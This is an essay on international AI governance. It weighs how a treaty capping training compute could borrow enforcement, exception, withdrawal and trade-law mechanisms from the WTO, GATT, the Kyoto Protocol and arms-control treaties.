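The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, provides a better model. A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%. Nobody had to put a price on the harm, and no other country had to pollute more in response. Under the same rule, State X would have to make up 1.95 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If its yearly budget for all large runs were 4 × 10²⁷, it would have about half of that left the following year. But State X would have to cooperate in its own punishment. Canada, which was far above its Kyoto limit, withdrew from the treaty before the penalty could apply.

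Other states could stop supplying chips to State X without its cooperation. If State X used 256,000 chips in the breach, State Y could withhold that many from future deliveries. If deliveries ran at 100,000 chips a quarter, the suspension would last almost eight months. This rule would be easy to apply and would not add to the world's compute, but it would do little to stop a training run already in progress, because State X would already have the chips it was using.

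How well a chip cut-off works also depends on who the violator is. China could replace some of the lost chips with its own. The United States mainly sells chips, so other states would have to retaliate by withholding something else, such as chipmaking machines or rare earths. Antigua's use of copyright is a precedent for retaliating in a different field from the breach, but a small country has little of any kind to withhold. WTO rules let only the complainant retaliate, which makes sense when the complainant bears most of the harm. But a breach of a compute cap endangers every member, so all of them should be able to join the response.

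### The enforcement terms in AI drafts

The two drafts have nearly the same procedure for disputes, which is much faster than the WTO's. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. If the executive council approves a surprise inspection (a "challenge inspection"), the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could therefore reach State X's data centre within a couple of weeks of the complaint, with more than three months of the run left.

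But the council has to approve the inspection first. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres, much as a government could once block a GATT ruling against itself. The earlier draft requires only a majority, which would make blocking harder. Blocking is harder still under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of its council votes against it within 12 hours. An AI agreement should copy this, or the WTO's rule that one side can't stop a panel, if the United States and China will accept it.

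If the council finds a state in violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, states should try measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans first. The drafts also ask the parties to agree in advance that they won't treat a proper protective action as aggression. A nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep this promise while another state is bombing its data centres.

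Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act, but they accept that no agreement can guarantee this. WTO deadlines were also ambitious, and they slipped as cases became more complicated. A deadline is more likely to hold if missing it has an automatic consequence. If State X didn't explain itself within five days, for example, the next chip shipment could stop without a vote.

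### Consultations and fact-finding without retaliation

The trade regime made much of its progress without strong enforcement. GATT's members authorised retaliation only once in 47 years, when they let the Netherlands limit imports of American wheat flour in 1952. Governments cut their tariffs in round after round even though the losing side in a dispute could block the ruling. This suggests that an AI agreement can start before its members have settled on penalties. Enforcement may still be necessary for AI, because a country can survive years of illegal tariffs but may not survive a catastrophic training run.

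Consultations require few resources, often work, and don't require either side to admit anything. In November 2026 China and Türkiye asked the other members to postpone adopting a panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles so that the two could keep negotiating. Shaw thinks the WTO's negotiating function is effectively dead but wants to keep its technical committees and its role as a place where governments can stop trade conflicts from escalating.

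A ruling can be useful even when no one retaliates. Hoekman and colleagues describe a case the United States won over the high prices that a Mexican telephone company charged foreign carriers. Mexico's government didn't appeal, and the ruling gave it an excuse to make a powerful company change its prices. A government that privately wanted to restrain one of its AI developers could use an adverse ruling in the same way.

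An AI agreement could begin with a right to ask questions, a short deadline for answers and a permanent team of fact-finders. The Cato Institute recommends permanent chairs for WTO panels, partly to make them faster. The case for permanence is stronger for AI, because a panel would have to understand the technology and have clearance to see secrets from the first day. The fact-finders would report whether a state had exceeded its cap, and governments would decide how to respond.

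This wouldn't stop a government that was determined to break its promise and didn't care who knew, but it could resolve false alarms, which might be common when rivals are watching each other's electricity use. States would have to be willing to use it. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, partly because asking for one amounts to accusing another government of cheating. Regular visits and frequent, routine questions would make it easier for State Y to raise its suspicions in the second month, while there was still time to stop the run.

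## Exceptions, withdrawal and conflicts with trade law

Governments sometimes exceed a limit for reasons that others would accept, such as an emergency at home. GATT has clauses for these situations, and a member that finds the rules intolerable can leave. An AI agreement would need rules on both exceptions and withdrawal. It would also have to fit with trade law, because refusing to sell chips to countries outside the agreement may break WTO rules.

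### Temporary protection after a surge in imports

Suppose country A has promised not to charge more than 10% on bicycles, but imports double in two years and local factories start to close. Article XIX of GATT, in the text the WTO publishes, lets A suspend its promise if the surge causes or threatens serious injury to its own producers. This is the safeguard clause. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* sets out the procedure:

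1. A investigates in public, hears from importers and exporters, and has to show that the imports caused the injury.
2. It can then raise the tariff on bicycles from all countries, except developing countries with very small shares of its imports. The increase can last up to four years, or eight if A shows that its industry still needs help and is adjusting.
3. If the increase lasts more than a year, A has to reduce it at regular intervals.
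4. A tries to agree on compensation with the exporting countries. If they can't agree within 30 days, the exporters can withdraw equivalent concessions. They have to wait three years if A has followed the rules and its imports have risen in absolute terms.

In urgent cases A can act before it finishes the investigation, for up to 200 days.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that an escape clause like this lets governments promise more, even though it seems to weaken the agreement. Leaders don't know how much pressure for protection they will face. In the model, two countries first bargain over the penalty for using the clause. They then set their trade barriers each year, while unpredictable shocks change the political pressure on them.

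In an invented example, a government would gain $10 million by breaking its promise for a year in ordinary times and $100 million by doing so in a crisis. Abandoning the agreement would cost it $60 million in lost future trade.

| Penalty for using the clause | Ordinary year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| $30 million | Keeps its promise | Uses the clause |
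| $80 million | Keeps its promise | Abandons the agreement |

With any penalty between $10 million and $60 million, the government breaks its promise only in a crisis and then returns to the agreement, which is the best result. Rosendorff and Milner add that an escape clause makes the initial agreement easier to reach, because governments bargain less hard over terms they can adjust later.

Governments seem to prefer escapes that don't require compensation. Bown (2002) reports that between 1987 and 1994 they took more than 700 antidumping measures, which require none, but only 18 safeguard measures. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, find that countries with antidumping laws were more likely to join the WTO, bound their tariffs more tightly and charged lower tariffs. Countries that already plan to open their markets may be more likely to pass such laws.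 Kucik and Reinhardt correct for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to test.

### Emergencies under a compute cap

A temporary tariff has little effect after the government lifts it, but State X would keep any model it trained above its cap during an emergency.

AI emergencies are also likely to affect several parties at once. Rosendorff and Milner assume that each country's political shocks are independent, though they say that shared shocks wouldn't change their main result. Their claim is plausible for tariffs, since two countries that use the clause in the same year lose only some trade. But the most likely emergency under an AI agreement is a sudden advance by a rival or an outsider. Every party would then want to use the clause at the same time, and the cap would fail when it was most needed.

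An emergency clause would be safer if it covered only the use of existing models, not the training of larger ones. During a pandemic, for example, State X might need to connect 1,000 chips at a hospital outside its declared sites, where its schedule allows only 100. The agreement could permit this for 90 days in return for daily inspections. Inspections would be a good penalty because they would inconvenience State X without adding to anyone's compute.

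### How far states can judge their own security

The safeguard clause deals with economic emergencies. GATT's security exception, Article XXI, is much broader. It lets a member withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and lets it carry out its duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace. It also allows any action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if one of three conditions applies:

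- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that supply a military establishment.
- The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review a member's use of this clause. A WTO panel first ruled on the question in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to judge the matter, and the United States, a third party in the case, also said the issue was not one for judges.

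The panel disagreed, reasoning in the WTO's *Russia* (2019) that the three conditions would be pointless if each member could decide for itself whether they applied. A panel can therefore check whether there really is a war or emergency, though members have wide discretion over what their security requires. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict or the danger of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels are not enough unless they raise concerns about defence or public order.

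The panel found support for this in the treaty's history. In 1947 the American negotiators argued among themselves over the wording. Some wanted the United States to be free to act as it saw fit, while others feared that other countries would abuse the same freedom and ruin the treaty.

Russia won the case anyway, because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified. It had to reveal very little. It described the emergency as a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country and pointed to a Ukrainian document that mentioned the annexation of Crimea. Kawase describes the panel's approach as a combination of objective review and a test of good faith. The good-faith test may be weak, since *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives for Russia's restrictions, which raises doubts about its good faith.

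The United States did less well in 2022, when panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye about its tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. According to *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* (2022), the emergency the United States relied on was mainly excess global steelmaking capacity. In China's case, the panel found that the tariffs broke American commitments and that the security exception didn't justify them (WTO, 2022). 小林's Japanese study of the ruling, *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, explains that the panel required an emergency at least comparable to war in seriousness.

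The United States rejected the rulings on the day they appeared. USTR (2022) said that American governments had held for over 70 years that WTO panels can't review national security issues. The United States then appealed to the empty Appellate Body, which put the cases on hold indefinitely (*United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*). The United States also said it would ask WTO members to adopt an official interpretation of Article XXI.

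In its December 2025 paper to the WTO, USTR stated the American position that what a member's security interests are, whether they are essential and what action they require are "subjective assessments that only a Member may make". The United States is right that trade judges know little about military threats and that governments can't show them secret intelligence. But on this reading a government could call any tariff a security measure, and no one could challenge it.

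### A security clause in an agreement about security

Copying Article XXI into an AI agreement would cause problems even if the panels have interpreted it correctly. Trade in bicycles rarely affects security, so a security exception leaves most of a trade treaty intact. But frontier AI is itself a security matter. If State X could train any model it considered necessary for its security, its ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be voluntary.

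Letting judges check for an emergency would help only a little. The 2019 panel's definition includes heightened tension, and the United States and China could each cite plenty of it. A breach by one would also increase the tension, which the other could use to justify its own breach.

Another idea is to let governments take security measures but require them to compensate the members they harm. GATT already allows members to bring "non-violation" claims against measures that harm them without breaking any rule. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) discusses the view that these claims should be the only remedy against security measures. The injured member could then get compensation without asking a panel to judge another member's security interests. This is a reasonable compromise for steel tariffs but not for a compute cap, because states shouldn't be able to exceed the cap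 in exchange for compensation.

The right to withhold information would be almost as damaging, because a state could use it to turn away inspectors. The managed access rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention is better. A state can cover sensitive equipment during an inspection, but it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it isn't breaking the treaty. Under an AI agreement, a state could hide its training code while letting inspectors see how many chips were running and for how long.

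Arms treaties usually protect a state's vital interests by letting it withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. As in the American reading of Article XXI, the state itself judges whether this condition is met, but it has to announce that it is leaving and wait. The other parties therefore know in advance that it will no longer be bound, whereas a security exception would let State X break the cap and still benefit from everyone else's restraint. An AI agreement should therefore have a withdrawal clause and no general security exception.

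### How much notice a departing state should give

Notice periods in arms treaties vary a lot:

| Treaty | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it, and left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
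| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty later expired |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Nobody has left |

Trade law has a comparable rule in GATT's Article XXIII, which lets a government that has suffered retaliation give notice of withdrawal within 60 days and leave 60 days later.

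Finke proposes that parties to a compute cap give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 international agreements in a study the paper cites. The proposal is based on how quickly a country can build a data centre. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one company finished a frontier data centre in about four. If the parties had to give longer notice, that state could catch up with them while they were still bound by the cap.

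This is a sensible way to choose a number, but it accounts only for the danger from outsiders. The departing state may be the greater danger, because it already has its data centres. A state with 2 million H100-equivalents could pass State X's ceiling about six days after its notice ran out. It could also spend the four-month notice period preparing the data and code for the run. The other parties would have the same four months to persuade it to stay or prepare a response, which isn't long for negotiations between rivals.

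Separate rules would handle these two dangers better. If inspectors or intelligence agencies found an outsider building a large data centre, the parties could vote to raise the cap for all of them within weeks. A state that wanted to leave on its own would have to give a year's notice. It should also have to keep its chips at declared sites and admit inspectors for a year after leaving, so the others could see what it was doing. A state determined to leave might ignore these duties, but that would at least give the others early warning.

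In 1993, North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, and many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. To avoid a similar dispute, an AI agreement should state that a cancelled notice expires and that a new one restarts the full notice period. It could also copy the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, under which a party that is fighting a war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over.

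### Whether members could lawfully cut off outsiders

Suppose the parties to an AI agreement refuse to sell chips to D, a WTO member that hasn't joined. Article XI of GATT prohibits almost all bans and quotas on exports as well as imports, including those that governments apply through licences. Since the parties would still sell chips to each other, they would also break the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I, and would need an exception to justify the refusal.

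In December 2022 China filed a WTO complaint about American controls on advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. USTR notes that the complaint also covered related services and technologies. The document numbers on the WTO's *Estados Unidos* (2022) show that China filed it under the agreements on goods, services, investment and intellectual property. Kanth (2022) reports in *Trade* that China accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far. China later asked the WTO to examine similar restrictions by Japan and the Netherlands, according to Ip's *China seeks WTO review of chip export restrictions led by US*.

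When Taiwan asked in early 2023 to join the consultations on China's complaint, USTR repeated the usual US position that WTO dispute settlement can't deal with national security. The complaint was only a request for consultations, so it didn't settle the law.

American chip controls would probably have a better chance before a panel than the steel tariffs did. Advanced chips have military uses, so the United States could rely on the condition about supplying a military establishment. It could also point to military tension with China, which is closer to the 2019 panel's idea of an emergency than excess steel. Neither argument would work well against Kenya. If the danger is that someone might lose control of an AI system, a panel would find no conflict between Kenya and the parties.

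The parties could then turn to Article XX, which covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". They would have to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim, a test that the 2019 panel said doesn't apply to the security exception. They would also have to avoid arbitrary discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. An export ban would be hard to defend if the parties were training ever larger models themselves, and easier to defend if they had accepted the same limits they wanted D to accept.

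A dispute over shrimp suggests how to pass the second test. The United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't require their boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. It lost the case in 1998, partly because it insisted on its own method and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries. It then accepted other methods that worked about as well and kept negotiating, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. The parties to an AI agreement should similarly sell chips to any country that follows equivalent rules, whether or not it has signed.

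The law depends on what the parties restrict:

| Restriction on D | Main obstacle | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| No chip exports to D | GATT Articles I and XI | Article XXI if D is a military rival, otherwise Article XX |
| No imports of goods made with D's AI | GATT Articles I and XI | Article XX, but the link to human life is weak for most goods |
| No sales of AI services to customers in D | Few clear obstacles | Often unnecessary |
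| No purchases of AI services from D | Equal treatment and market-access promises under GATS | The similar exceptions in GATS |

The third row reflects the scope of the services agreement (GATS), which mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell in a member's market and contains much less about a member that stops its own companies from selling abroad. The parties could therefore cut off D's access to their models and rented chips with less legal risk than if they stopped shipping chips to D. D could still argue that its own AI companies need foreign computing to compete, and China's decision to include GATS in its complaint suggests it sees some way to bring a claim.

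Two other routes would give the parties more certainty. One is a binding Security Council resolution, which could make the chip ban lawful because Article XXI protects action that a member takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter. The United States and China could each veto the resolution, but they might support it if they had already agreed on an AI treaty. Russia, Britain or France could still block it.

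WTO members can also grant a waiver. In 2003 they granted one for the Kimberley Process, under which participating countries trade rough diamonds only with each other, to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamond sales. A waiver for chips would be harder to get because countries that resent American export controls would probably object. The rules allow a three-quarters vote, but members normally decide by consensus.

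Even if D won its case, the parties could appeal to the empty Appellate Body and keep the ban in place. But D could then retaliate without permission, for example by stopping exports of minerals that chipmakers need. The parties would do better to get a waiver or a resolution before starting the ban, especially if they wanted other countries to trust their new rules.

### Source-code clauses and model audits

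Some trade agreements could also hinder inspections. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), a government can't demand the source code of software owned by a company from another member, or algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of letting the company sell or use the software in its country. The Trans-Pacific agreement known as the CPTPP has a narrower ban, which covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

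Governments agreed to these clauses to stop other governments from forcing companies to hand over trade secrets. They were mostly thinking of ordinary software, in which programmers write the instructions. It isn't clear that an AI model's weights count as source code or as an algorithm, but the program that trains the model almost certainly counts as source code.

Many audits would not be affected, because a regulator can test a model's answers through an API, ask for its safety records or measure a data centre's electricity use without seeing any code. The clauses also don't prevent a government from demanding code from its own companies. They become a problem when an auditor needs to read a foreign developer's training program, for example to check whether the developer reported its compute correctly.

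Under an exception in the USMCA, a regulator or court can require a company to provide its code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, as long as it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. An inquiry into a suspected breach would clearly qualify. A rule that every developer must submit its code before release might not, because lawyers could argue that a routine check of everyone isn't "specific". The exception also refers to regulators and courts of the member countries, so it may not cover inspectors from an international AI body.

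The CPTPP has no such broad exception for regulators, but it lets governments require companies to change their code to comply with other laws. Its general exceptions for health and security would also still apply.

These clauses would not affect inspections between the United States and China, which have no trade agreement with a source-code clause. They would matter more for a wider AI agreement that includes countries like Canada, Japan and Mexico. To avoid a conflict, its members could agree that its inspection rules override any source-code clauses between them, or they could let each country's own regulator read the code and tell the international inspectors only whether the developer had stayed within its limit.
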